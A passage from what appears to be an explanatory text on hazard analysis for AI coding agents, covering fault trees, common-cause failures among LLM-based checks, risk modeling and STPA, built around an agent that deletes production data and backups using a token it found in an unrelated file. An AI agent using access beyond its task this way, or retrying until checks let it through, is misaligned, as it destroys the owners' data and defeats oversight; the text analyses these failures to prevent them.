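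A defender of alignment can reply that such a car is not aligned, because human values include not injuring cyclists. Khlaaf anticipates this reply and argues that even if developers specify the values to prevent harm, a complex system that meets those specifications will still produce harms that nobody explored, so someone has to carry out a risk assessment.

The reply has some merit as an objection to Khlaaf's definitions, because she moves from "human values" to the intent behind a particular product, and these can differ a great deal. If alignment means that everything a system does accords with human values, including the value of avoiding harm, then a fully aligned system is safe almost by definition. But in that sense, "aligned" only describes the goal. Developers could not know that they had reached it without examining what the system might do in each situation, which is what Khlaaf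 wants them to do.

If alignment means only that the system tries to avoid harm, the reply fails, because a system can try to avoid harm and still lack the information it needs to do so. Suppose the agent in the running example cares about the company's data but relies on a mistaken note that its credential opens only the test database. It could delete everything in good faith. Similarly, the two backup agents could both mean well but not know about each other.

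Khlaaf goes too far, though, when she says that alignment should not count as a subset of safety. An agent disposed to avoid harm may stop and ask in a situation no safety engineer foresaw. The agent in the PocketOS case found a token in an unrelated file and used it based on a guess, and a more cautious disposition might well have prevented the deletion. Her complaint that alignment is subjective also applies to safety, since stakeholders decide which losses are unacceptable.

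### Stating where a system is meant to work

Khlaaf proposes borrowing the operational design domain from automated driving, which describes the conditions under which a system is designed to work. A car's domain might be motorways in clear weather, and its safety there would be little evidence of its safety on city streets in snow. Khlaaf points out that aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design under specific requirements and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle. She thinks it equally unproductive to begin by assessing a general-purpose model for every conceivable task.

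Her domain for an AI system has five headings:

- the application, such as medicine or law
- the people involved, from users to those who label the data
- the "vector", meaning the part of the system or its surroundings through which harm could arise, such as training data or an interface
- protected characteristics, such as race or disability
- the assets at stake, such as data and money

Assessors go through the combinations and record the hazards they find. One entry concerns a skin-cancer classifier whose training data did not represent all skin tones, which could cause it to miss cancers in patients who are not white. The assessors then rate the risk of each hazard, choose measures against it and rate the risk again, until no unacceptable risk remains.

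In the running example, the domain could be defined as cleaning up test databases, with the test data as the only asset within reach. Anyone who compared this description with the credential would see that they don't match. But writing down a domain does not confine an agent to it, and a coding agent's domain changes whenever someone gives it a new tool or password. A car can detect that it has left the motorway, but an agent that finds an unfamiliar token may have no comparable signal that it has left its domain.

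The domain also matters for the definition of a hazard. Leveson and Thomas assume worst-case environmental conditions, but someone must decide which conditions to consider. A stated domain helps with that decision, as long as the analyst does not use it to exclude conditions that the system will meet.

### Three uses of the word "hazard"

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses "hazard" differently. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The harm can be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property (which includes financial harm), communities or the environment. An AI hazard is the same kind of event or circumstance, but one that "could plausibly lead" to an incident. The definition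 includes near misses, so an OECD hazard can be an event that is already over, whereas an STPA hazard is always a state.

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers dangers that exist when nothing has broken. It attributes them to functional insufficiencies, meaning that either the specification is incomplete or the technology cannot perform well enough in some situation, as when low sun dazzles a camera. The omitted requirement on the Mars Polar Lander would be a good example of an incomplete specification. Strictly speaking, a functional insufficiency is a cause of dangerous behaviour, not the hazard itself, which the standard defines as a potential source of harm resulting from that behaviour. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions.

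The three approaches would produce quite different records for the running example. The ISO 21448 row is an analogy, since the standard covers only vehicles.

| Approach | Before the deletion | After the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | A hazard: one command can destroy the production data and every copy | A loss: the bookings are gone |
| OECD | An AI hazard: use of the agent with this credential could plausibly harm property | An AI incident: harm to property |
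| ISO 21448 | A functional insufficiency: the agent's specification does not limit deletions to test data, or the model can't reliably tell test data from production data | Harm resulting from that insufficiency, with the clean-up request as the trigger |

The credential fits poorly into the last row. If the company set its scope by mistake, an engineer might treat that as a fault and apply ISO 26262 instead. STPA's wording avoids this problem because the hazard is the same whatever caused it.

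Suppose a colleague had noticed the agent's plan and cancelled it just in time. Perset and Aranda would count this as a near miss, and therefore as an AI hazard. An STPA analyst would not add a hazard to the list, because exposure of the data was already on it, though the episode would be a good reason to raise the risk estimate.

The OECD's usage suits its purpose. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* explains that the definitions support a common system for reporting incidents and a monitor that collects them from public sources. Because these sources mostly cover things that have happened, a credential that has granted too much access for months without causing trouble is unlikely to appear in the monitor until an agent uses it, even though it meets the OECD's definition of a hazard.

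## Fault trees: tracing a loss back to its causes

Once a company has decided which losses it can't accept, it needs to work out how each could happen. Fault tree analysis starts from one unwanted event and reasons backwards to the combinations of causes that would produce it. The standard text is the *Fault Tree Handbook*, which Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) still described it as the leading technical source on the method.

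### Building the tree from the top

The unwanted event is called the top event. Vesely and colleagues advise choosing it carefully, because the analysis becomes unmanageable if the event is too general and too narrow if it is very specific. Engineers examined the whole Minuteman nuclear missile system using only three fault trees, one of them for the accidental ignition of a motor. In the running example, a suitable top event is the company's permanent loss of its production data during one clean-up task. "The agent does something harmful" would be too general.

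The analyst then looks for the immediate causes of the top event, meaning the conditions directly below it that are necessary and sufficient to produce it. Here, the immediate causes are that the live database disappears and that nobody can restore a backup. The overbroad credential belongs further down the tree. The analyst treats each immediate cause as a new top event and looks for its causes in the same way, stopping at basic events, which need no further breakdown. If the aim is to calculate a probability, the analyst should choose basic events for which data exist.

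Logic gates connect the levels. Under an AND gate, the event above occurs only if all the events below it occur. Under an OR gate, any one of them is enough. The tree for the running example could look like this, with an administrator's mistake added as a second way to lose the database:

- The company permanently loses its production data (AND)
  - The live database disappears (OR)
    - The agent deletes it (AND)
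      - The agent sends a delete command for the wrong target
      - The production database accepts the agent's credential
    - An administrator deletes it by mistake
  - The company cannot restore a backup

Vesely and colleagues point out that an event under an OR gate is really a more specific description of the event above, not a cause of it. "An administrator deletes it by mistake", for instance, describes one way that "the live database disappears". The events under an AND gate jointly cause the event above. So if an event under an OR gate looks like a cause that needs help from something else, an AND gate is probably missing. For example, an analyst might put "the agent sends a delete command for the wrong target" directly under "the live database disappears". But the command deletes nothing unless the database accepts the credential, and leaving out that condition would hide an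 opportunity to stop the deletion.

The handbook uses "fault" more broadly than the 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues does. In the handbook, the term covers any event that contributes to the top event, including a component working properly at the wrong moment. Vesely and colleagues give the example of a drawbridge that opens unexpectedly because its attendant gave the command too early. The bridge has not failed, but its opening belongs in the tree as a "command fault". The production database in the running example also has a command fault, because it correctly carries out a command it should never have received.

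### Minimal cut sets

A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of basic events that is sufficient for the top event. If any event in the set does not occur, the remaining ones are not enough. Analysts find these sets by writing the tree as an equation in Boolean algebra, where a dot means AND and a plus sign means OR. Let W be the command for the wrong target, P the acceptance of the credential by the production database, M the administrator's mistake and B the lack of a usable backup. The top event T is then:

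T = (W·P + M)·B = W·P·B + M·B

The tree therefore has two minimal cut sets. One contains the wrong command, the accepted credential and the missing backup, and the other contains the administrator's mistake and the missing backup.

Cut sets are useful even without probabilities, because the smallest ones are usually the most worrying. Vesely and colleagues describe a reactor that receives water through one valve from two pumps, either of which is sufficient. The reactor loses its water if both pumps fail or if the valve fails closed. The valve failure is a cut set with one member, so the design violates the common rule that no single failure should bring down the system.

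The same reasoning applies to the PocketOS incident. By Crane's account, the backups were inside the volume that the agent deleted. Deleting the volume therefore made B true automatically, and the cut set shrank from three events to two. The company had a backup, but it provided no protection against this kind of deletion. (Railway's separate disaster copies, which eventually saved the data, would be another event in a complete tree.)

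Larger trees are harder to handle because they can have so many minimal cut sets. Vesely and colleagues mention a tree with 299 basic events and 324 gates that had more than 64 million. Analysts usually kept only the sets with one, two or perhaps three events, because they expected larger combinations to occur rarely. This is sensible only if the events are independent, meaning that one occurring does not change the probability of the others.

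### Putting numbers on the tree

Vesely and colleagues stress that a fault tree is a qualitative model, although analysts can use it to calculate probabilities. If the basic events are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of the probabilities of its members. The analyst then adds the results for all the cut sets:

P(T) ≈ the sum, over all minimal cut sets, of the product of the probabilities in each set

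This is the rare-event approximation. It slightly overstates the probability because it double-counts cases in which two cut sets occur together. The result is generally within 10 per cent of the true value when the total is below 0.1.

All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Basic event | Probability per task |
|---|---|
| The agent sends a delete command for the wrong target | 0.001 |
| The production database accepts the credential in use | 0.2 |
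| An administrator deletes the production database by mistake | 0.00001 |
| The company cannot restore a backup, for an unrelated reason | 0.01 |

The 0.2 means that one task in five runs with a credential that is too broad. The cut set involving the agent has a probability of 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.01, or 2 in a million. The administrator's mistake adds 0.00001 × 0.01, or 1 in 10 million, for a total of 2.1 in a million. The double counting amounts to about 2 in 100 billion, which is small enough to ignore.

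Now suppose the same credential also opens the backup store. An agent that deletes the wrong database may well delete the backups in the same operation. The calculation must then use the probability of losing the backups given that the agent has deleted the database, instead of the 1 per cent chance that a backup is unusable for some unrelated reason. If that probability is 0.5, the chance of a loss per task is 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1 in 10,000. A company that runs 10,000 such tasks a year would then expect, on average, one loss through the agent every year instead of one every 50 years.

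The tree has the same shape in both cases, so an analyst could draw it correctly, use an accurate figure for the general reliability of the backups, and still underestimate the risk by a factor of 50. Vesely and colleagues require analysts to include this kind of dependence in the definition of the event, so the last event becomes "no usable backup, given the deletion". If the second event always follows the first, it adds no protection.

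Vesely and colleagues warn that when every cut set has two or more members, dependence between members can make the true probability much higher than the calculated one. They consider such results useful for comparing designs but not as absolute values. In the example, moving the backups out of the credential's reach lowers the probability by a factor of 50. Cutting the share of tasks with an overbroad credential from one in five to one in a hundred lowers it by a factor of 20. This comparison doesn't depend on the 0.001, the number the company is least likely to know.

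### Event trees run forward

An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches forward according to whether each safeguard works, whereas a fault tree starts from a failure and works back to its possible causes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) credits the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 with the first large-scale use of both methods to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.

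In the running example, the initiating event could be the agent sending a delete command for the production database. The table follows this event through two branching points, using the same invented numbers.

| Credential | Backup | Outcome | Probability with separate backups | Probability if the credential opens the backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | Not needed | No damage | 0.8 | 0.8 |
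| Accepted | Usable | Temporary outage | 0.198 | 0.1 |
| Accepted | Not usable | Permanent loss | 0.002 | 0.1 |

Multiplying the last row by 0.001, the probability of the command, gives the same 2 in a million and 1 in 10,000 as before. But the event tree also includes the temporary outage, which with separate backups is 99 times as likely as permanent loss. A fault tree for permanent loss leaves out the outage because it is a different outcome. The event tree leaves out the administrator's mistake because it does not begin with a command from the agent. Analysts should use an event tree to find everything that could follow from an agent's mistake, and a fault tree to find all the ways to lose the data. They can also combine the two, for instance by using a fault tree to work out why a safeguard in an event tree might not work.

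### When one cause defeats several safeguards

A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause makes several components fail. Vesely and colleagues give the example of an operator who miscalibrates every sensor in a plant. To look for such causes, they suggest labelling each basic event by categories such as manufacturer, location, maintenance and energy source. If all the events in a cut set share a label, one cause might trigger all of them. The analyst then has to judge whether it could. Vesely and colleagues describe this judgment as the hardest and slowest part of the work.

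Several of their categories carry over to AI agents. "Manufacturer" could be the model's developer, and "location" could be the cloud account. An agent's owner might add categories for the credential, the system prompt and any stored notes that several components read. In the running example, labelling events by credential would immediately connect the database deletion with the loss of the backups.

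The beta-factor model is a simple way to calculate the effect of common causes. It divides each component's failures into those that it shares with the others and those that are its own. The shared fraction is β (beta). For two checks that each miss a proportion q of dangerous actions, the proportion that both miss is approximately:

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

Suppose the company has two programs that review each deletion, and each misses 10 per cent of the wrong ones. If their misses were independent, 1 per cent of wrong deletions would get past both. But suppose a fifth of each program's misses are shared, perhaps because both programs read the same mistaken note about what the credential gives access to. The shared misses are 2 per cent of all wrong deletions. Each program also misses another 8 per cent independently, and these misses coincide in 0.64 per cent of cases. In total, 2.64 per cent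 of wrong deletions get past both programs, more than two and a half times the figure for independent checks.

Adding more checks does little to solve the problem. The table shows this for checks with the same miss rate, on the assumption that the shared misses defeat every check.

| Number of checks | All misses independent | A fifth of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% |
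| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |

Adding more checks can't bring the proportion below 2 per cent. The company would do better to find out why the programs miss the same cases and fix that, for example by making one of them query the credential's actual scope instead of reading the note.

If the checks are themselves language models, they probably share some of their misses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models' errors are correlated, and substantially more so when the models share a developer or base architecture. The correlation is also higher between more accurate models. The researchers conclude that models' errors are converging as the models improve. They see this as a problem for multi-agent systems and for systems in which one model judges another's work.

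Choosing the two most accurate models as checks may therefore bring less benefit than their individual scores suggest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that better models cut each check's miss rate from 10 to 5 per cent but raise the shared fraction from a fifth to a half. Together, the two checks then miss 2.56 per cent of wrong deletions, only slightly less than the previous 2.64 per cent.

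However, the study's main measure can't be used directly as β. It is the rate at which two models agree on a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. This sensibly avoids counting two models as similar just because they both know the right answer. But a check that allows or blocks a deletion has only one way to be wrong about a dangerous one, so two checks that both miss it agree automatically. The company needs to know how often one check misses a deletion that the other has missed. The researchers also calculated how often models agree when at least one of them is wrong, which is closer to what the company needs, and found similar results. They acknowledge that their measures treat all wrong answers alike. Some wrong answers are nearer to the truth, and better models might choose them for that reason, so part of the convergence may have a fairly benign explanation.

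Using models from different developers therefore seems a reasonable precaution, but the models' errors may still be correlated. The best estimate of β would come from running both checks on the same set of dangerous actions and counting the actions that both miss.

### Whether the method suits software

Khlaaf lists fault tree analysis among the hardware techniques she considers unsuitable for AI systems. Engineers can measure how often a type of hardware component breaks and how long it takes to repair, because hardware components fail at random from causes such as radiation. She regards software failures as systematic, with causes in the design, so she thinks treating them as random is technically infeasible and distracts engineers from finding those causes.

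A systematic fault can still have a meaningful probability because the conditions that activate it vary. In the running example, 0.001 means that one clean-up task in a thousand has the features that lead this agent to choose the wrong target. Khlaaf's objection still matters because this number depends on the tasks, the prompt and the model, and a change to any of them can make it out of date. Agents have no equivalent of the failure-rate tables that Vesely and colleagues provide for valves and relays, and it is hard to see how such a table could stay accurate for long.

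She also objects that hardware techniques concentrate on the failures of parts and miss failures that emerge from the whole system. Her detailed argument is about failure modes and effects analysis, which lists how each component could fail and traces the effects. It is less convincing against fault trees, which start from a system-level event and can include components that work as designed.

A more fundamental problem is that analysts can only include events they have thought of. Vesely and colleagues say that a fault tree covers only the faults the analyst considers most credible. They also ridicule reliability estimates such as 1 in 10 quadrillion, because a system with such an estimate will fail much sooner in a way that nobody considered. The tree for the running example includes a credential that the company issued to the agent. In the PocketOS incident, the agent found its token in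 an unrelated file, and an analyst who had considered only issued credentials would have missed this route.

Interactions are also easy to overlook. In the earlier example, one agent paused backups for eight days while another deleted backups after seven. A fault tree can represent this as an AND gate joining a long pause with a short retention period, but the method doesn't prompt the analyst to look for conflicts between correct instructions, whereas STPA does. A single gate also doesn't represent repeated exchanges well. If an agent tries again each time a check refuses its request, the probability of success depends on how the agent responds to earlier refusals.

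Using fault trees without numbers avoids most of Khlaaf's objection. The cut sets still show which safeguards a single event could defeat, and the labels still show which causes are shared. This is probably enough for a company with one coding agent. But leaving out the numbers has drawbacks. NASA says it gave up quantitative risk analysis because an early calculation gave such a low probability of mission success. It relied instead on failure modes and effects analysis and other qualitative methods, and recognised the importance of quantitative analysis only after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Without numbers, it is also hard to choose between two improvements when both remove a weakness but the company can afford only one.

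### Bayesian networks for dependent causes

Bayesian networks are a better tool than fault trees when causes depend on each other. A network consists of variables connected by arrows. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of its values for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. In the running example, the credential's scope could have one arrow to the deletion of the database and another to the loss of the backups. The diagram would then show the dependence that the fault tree represented only within a single number.

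*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) compares a fault tree with a causal Bayesian network for an automated car with two kinds of sensor. The fault tree treats heavy traffic and hidden objects as independent, although heavy traffic hides more objects. The network includes this connection. According to the fault tree, the system would never miss an object if heavy traffic were eliminated, while the network predicts that the probability of a miss would fall by a factor of about 3.6. Part of the difference arises because the network also allows for imperfect gates, in which the usual causes don't always produce the effect. The numbers don't come from a real car, so the example doesn't show how large the difference usually is.

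The direction of the arrows matters as well. In another of their examples, brightness on its own makes a camera worse at detecting objects, but the camera detects them better in bright conditions because the weather affects both brightness and detection. An engineer who brightened every picture because of this correlation would raise the rate of missed objects from 5.5 to 5.66 per cent, whereas aiming for medium brightness would lower it to 5.39 per cent. A company could make the same mistake with agents. If it requires human approval only for dangerous jobs, its records may show more accidents in jobs with approval, and somebody may conclude that approval does harm.

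Jackson and colleagues note that a standard Bayesian network can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent an attacker and a defender who keep responding to each other. Its probability tables also grow exponentially with the number of connected variables, and someone has to supply every number in them.

### Where quantitative AI risk models get their numbers

Researchers estimating the risk from advanced AI systems usually have no failure records, so they ask experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) develops its approach mainly on attacks in which criminals use language models to break into computer systems, so it deals with deliberate misuse rather than accidents like the one in the running example. It divides a scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability of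 success at each step of an attack, and the damage from a successful attack. Like an event tree, the analysis runs forward from an initiating event.

They first estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Next, they choose indicators of what a model can do, such as its score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), and ask experts how much a model with a given score would change each factor. The experts follow the IDEA protocol, a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel makes estimates in rounds. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range. The researchers fit a probability distribution to each set of answers and run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for every factor and calculates the loss. This produces a range of possible losses, which can support a claim such as "there is an X per cent probability of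 more than Y dollars of damage a year".

Because few people are experts in both AI and the relevant field, Murray and colleagues also explore using language models as estimators, after comparing the models' answers with those of human experts. Simulated experts that run on the same model are likely to make correlated errors, so agreement among ten of them could give a false impression of certainty.

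Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), whose method Murray and colleagues describe, use broad bands of probability instead of precise values. They multiply the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that somebody misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows if they do. Each probability after the first is conditional on the previous step, as the 0.5 for the backups was conditional on the deletion. This allows for dependence between the steps, as long as whoever makes the estimate keeps the condition in mind.

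Murray and colleagues describe their method as validated through extensive use on cyber attacks. But they acknowledge that there is little data on harm directly linked to AI, which makes it difficult to check risk models against reality. Their validation can show that the method is workable and its results plausible, but not yet that its predictions are accurate.

### What remains unsolved

Jackson and colleagues listed open problems, based partly on a workshop with 22 experts. They focus mainly on catastrophic risk, especially from cyber attacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found no agreement on whether fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks or some other structure suits a given kind of AI risk. If two groups model the same scenario with different structures, their results are hard even to compare.

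Dependence is still a problem in these newer models. Most of them treat their parameters as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at the others. Representing the dependence requires estimating more numbers. Five parameters have 10 pairs that might be correlated, and ten parameters have 45. These extra estimates may be so uncertain that they make the model worse.

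Analysts can model only a small share of the possible scenarios, and they have no objective test of whether they have chosen enough of them. Workshop participants suggested that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds. Such an estimate can help identify the main routes to harm, but it is weak evidence that a system is safe enough to release. Adding detail to a model with poor data may only make it look more accurate. Most models also describe a single moment, while attackers and defenders keep changing their methods.

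Validation is the most difficult problem. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with records of floods, but the catastrophes in these models of AI risk have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks, such as testing how much the result changes when an uncertain input changes. They also suggest building several models with different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of the expected damage but the same ranking of possible precautions, the ranking may be good enough to act on. Vesely and colleagues similarly advise using doubtful totals only for comparison.

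The company in the running example is in a much better position, because it can test most of its numbers separately. It could never confirm a risk of 2 in a million by waiting for losses, since it would need about 1.5 million tasks without a loss to be 95 per cent confident that the risk was no higher. But about 3,000 clean-up tasks on an isolated copy without a single wrong target would support an error rate of at most 0.001 for the agent. An audit would show how many tasks run with an overbroad credential, and regularly restoring backups would show how often they are unusable. To find out whether the backups survive a deletion, the company could let an agent delete the database in an isolated copy with the same permissions.

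## Unsafe control actions and how STPA finds them

Fault trees can miss causes that no analyst thinks of, and STPA is a more systematic way to look for them. The analyst lists the commands that people and programs in the system can give, works out when each would be dangerous, and then looks for reasons it might be given at those times.

### Accidents as a control problem

Every hazard analysis relies on an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen. Fault tree analysis is based on the assumption that one event leads to another until a loss occurs. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) argues that such chains leave out factors such as components that behave as intended, loops in which an effect influences its own cause, and the reasons for people's decisions. This is slightly unfair to fault trees, which can include correct behaviour at the wrong moment, as in Vesely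 and colleagues' drawbridge example. But such a tree would include only the attendant's early command, not why the attendant thought it was time to open the bridge.

STPA is based on a model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. According to STAMP, accidents happen when nothing keeps a system's behaviour within safe limits. Leveson and Thomas accept that chains of failures cause some accidents, but accidents can also happen when working parts interact badly. For example, if every airline chose its own routes and times, too many aircraft might try to land in Chicago at 5 p.m., even if nothing was wrong with any of them. Air traffic control prevents this by enforcing limits across all the aircraft.

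Leveson and Thomas use "control" so broadly that it includes spare components, maintenance procedures, government regulation and insurance. Investigators can therefore describe almost any accident as a case of inadequate control, which makes the claim that inadequate control causes accidents hard to disprove. A better test of STAMP is whether it helps engineers find causes they would otherwise have missed.

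### The control loop

STAMP represents control as a loop. A controller sends control actions, or commands, to a controlled process and receives feedback about the results. The controller has a process model, which is its representation of the process, and a control algorithm, which it uses to choose the next control action.

In the running example, the list of databases the agent receives from the provider is feedback. The agent's process model now includes the belief that everything on the list is test data. Its control algorithm, here the language model's decision-making and the rules in the harness, selects a delete command. The command is the control action, and the databases are the controlled process.

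Leveson and Thomas use the word "belief" even for the numerical settings of a simple industrial regulator, so using it for a language model doesn't require a view on whether the model has a mind. Part of an agent's process model is text that anyone can read, such as its notes and the results of earlier commands. The rest depends on how the language model interprets that text, which is much harder to inspect.

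One of their cases shows how the loop can go wrong when feedback is missing. At an Austrian university, pilots kept breaking the brake pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals lasted well in real aircraft. A real aircraft tips forward slightly as it stops. The simulator's software didn't reproduce this movement, so the pilots braked harder and for longer than they needed to. Adding the movement would remove the cause of the excessive braking, which stronger pedals would have left in place.

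In the other case, the pilots' mistake began with a false belief. When a Tupolev airliner landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012, the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the software kept the thrust reversers from deploying. The pilots believed the reversers would deploy as usual and increased engine power to stop faster. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment.

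Thomas takes four conditions for control from the cybernetician Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it. The operations team in the running example has the goal of protecting the company's data and can affect the agent by revoking its credential. But if nobody tells the team what the credential gives access to, the team can't observe the danger, and its model of the agent's access may be wrong.

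The loop also works for software that controls nothing physical. In slides from a workshop on STPA (USENIX, 2025), the controlled process is a live software service, and the controller is an engineer who can return the service to its previous version. The feedback includes error counts, the progress of the new version's release and customer complaints.

### Step one: losses, hazards and constraints

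The handbook by Leveson and Thomas divides STPA into four steps. In the first, stakeholders choose the losses they want to prevent, and the analyst identifies the hazards that could lead to them. The handbook recommends keeping the list of hazards short, usually no more than seven to ten, and avoiding the word "unsafe" in it, because the list is meant to define what "unsafe" means.

The company in the running example wants to avoid two losses: the permanent loss of customers' bookings and an interruption to its booking service. The table lists three hazards and gives each a short name.

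| Hazard | Description | Losses it could cause | System constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed data | One command can destroy the live bookings and every copy of them. | Permanent loss, interruption | No single command may be able to destroy the bookings and every copy. |
| Missing data | Live bookings are missing or incomplete. | Permanent loss, interruption | Live bookings must remain complete. |
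| No backup | The company has no recent, usable backup of the bookings. | Permanent loss | A recent, usable backup must always exist. |

Each constraint states that a hazard must not occur. Leveson and Thomas also recommend constraints for when a hazard occurs anyway. For example, if live bookings go missing, the company must detect this and restore them within a stated time. They advise against choosing a solution at this stage. "The backups must have a separate password" would be premature, because delaying every deletion might work better.

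### Step two: the control structure

The analyst now draws the system as a set of control loops, with the controllers that have the most authority at the top. Control actions go down the diagram and feedback goes up. The same component can be a controller in one loop and a controlled process in another. In the running example, the agent controls the databases and the backup store. An approver controls the agent by accepting or refusing its commands, and an operations team controls it by managing its credential.

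To work out what feedback each controller needs, Leveson and Thomas start with its responsibilities. They ask what it must know to carry them out, then how it could find out. Suppose the company's current design looks like this:

| Controller | Control actions | Responsibility | What it needs to know | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations team | Issue or revoke a credential | Limit the agent's access to what its task requires | Which databases the credential opens | None |
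| Approver | Approve or refuse a command | Stop deletions outside the task | Which database the command would affect | The text of the command |
| Agent | Run a command | Delete only test data | Which databases hold live data | A list of database names |

None of the three controllers receives the information it needs. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the structure sometimes makes such flaws obvious before any further analysis. Google chose to teach its engineers this part of STPA first because it is useful on its own.

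Beginners can find it hard to decide who controls whom. The agent's request for approval prompts the approver to respond, but the agent doesn't control the approver. Leveson and Thomas make the same point about pilots, who can declare an emergency and get a response from air traffic control without having authority over it. A line from the approver to the agent means only that the approver can send a decision, not that the agent will obey it. A refusal will normally stop the command if the harness enforces it, but may not if the only enforcement is a sentence in the prompt.

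### Step three: unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. There are four types:

- The controller does not give a control action that safety requires.
- The controller gives a control action that causes a hazard.
- The controller gives a potentially safe control action too early, too late or in the wrong order.
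- The controller stops a continuous control action too soon or continues it for too long.

A well-formed description has five parts, which this example labels:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | The agent |
| Type | runs (it gives the control action) |
| Control action | a delete command |
| Context | when the target is the production database |
| Linked hazard | (missing data) |

The context is the most important part of an unsafe control action. A delete command is dangerous only in some contexts, and if it were dangerous in all of them, nobody would let the agent use it. The context must describe the actual situation, not what the controller believes. "The agent deletes the production database because it thinks it is a test database" mixes the unsafe control action with one of its possible causes, and an analyst who writes it that way may overlook the other causes.

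The next table applies the four types to one control action from each controller. The linked hazard is in brackets.

| Control action | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run command (agent) | The agent does not run the command to resume backups after its work has paused them. (No backup) | The agent runs a delete command when the target is the production database. (Missing data) | The agent deletes the last good backup before a new one is complete. (No backup) | The agent keeps a repeating clean-up job running after a test database has gone into live use. (Missing data) |
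| Approve command (approver) | The approver does not approve a restore command when live bookings are missing. (Missing data) | The approver approves a delete command when the target is the production database. (Missing data) | The approver approves a restore command after the only good backup has expired. (Missing data) | The approver leaves a standing approval for deletions in force when the agent starts a job on the production database. (Missing data) |
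| Revoke credential (operations team) | The team does not revoke a credential that opens the production database and the backups. (Exposed data) | The team revokes a credential when the backup program depends on it. (No backup) | The team revokes a credential after the agent has begun to delete live bookings. (Missing data) | Not applicable, because revoking is a single act. |

The table lists both refusing a command and revoking a credential as possible causes of hazards, even though they seem cautious. A company that had thought only about stopping the agent might have missed this.

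Analysts disregard the company's existing safeguards when they write the list. Approving the deletion of the production database is an unsafe control action even if the backups are excellent, because the backups might fail when needed and nobody would want the approval even if they worked. Leveson and Thomas describe STPA as a worst-case method, so analysts don't estimate how likely each entry is.

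They also claim that the four types are "provably complete". This is plausible as a claim about the form of a command, particularly because the second type includes commands with the wrong amount or direction. For example, an agent that deletes every database with "test" in its name may delete too much if a live database is called "latest". But the four types do not give a complete list of contexts, so an analyst who uses them could still be unaware that a database called "latest" exists.

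The analyst also restates each unsafe control action as a constraint on the controller. For example, the agent must not run a delete command on the production database, and the approver must not approve one. These constraints do little to explain how a controller could break them by mistake.

### Step four: loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains how an unsafe control action could occur, or why a safe one might not have its intended effect. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons for a controller's unsafe behaviour: the controller breaks down physically, its control algorithm is flawed, another controller gives it an unsafe command, or its process model is wrong. A process model can be wrong because feedback is false, because the controller misinterprets or ignores correct feedback, because feedback arrives late or not at all, or because the design omits necessary feedback.

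In one scenario, the agent runs a delete command on the production database. It believes that its credential gives access only to test databases because it read this in a note from an earlier job. It asks the provider for a list of databases and receives a correct one, but the names don't show which database is live. Relying on the note, the agent assumes they are all test databases and deletes them. Since the credential also gives access to the backup store, the backups are deleted too, and the company permanently loses its bookings.

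Telling the agent not to delete production data would not prevent this, because the agent already believes it is following that instruction. A more useful safety constraint from this scenario is that a delete command must take effect only if the provider's current records show that the target holds no live data. The constraint leaves open whether the harness, the provider or another program should make the check, but it rules out relying on the agent's notes.

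The other scenario begins with the operations team, which does not revoke a credential that opens the production database and the backups. The team asked for a credential limited to test data and assumes that it got one. Nothing in the company's design shows the credential's actual scope, and earlier jobs did not reveal it because they used only the test database. The hazard of exposed data is still present when the agent receives a task that involves deleting several databases.

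The constraint here is that the operations team must learn what each credential actually allows before an agent uses it, and again whenever that changes. The team must also revoke any credential that allows more than the task requires. At PocketOS, telling Crane to be careful with powerful tokens would not have helped much, because he didn't know that his web-domain token was powerful.

Leveson and Thomas warn against replacing such scenarios with a list of single causes, such as "wrong note" or "no scope report". A list would hide the fact that the note is dangerous partly because the database names are unhelpful and partly because the credential is too broad. To extend a scenario to security, the analyst also asks whether an attacker could produce the same condition, for example by planting the note.

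STPA also covers cases in which the controller acts correctly but a hazard still occurs. The operations team might revoke the credential in time, but the provider might check credentials only at the start of a session, so an agent already at work could continue for another hour. A company that looked only for mistakes by its operations team would miss this problem.

### Thomas's formal scenarios

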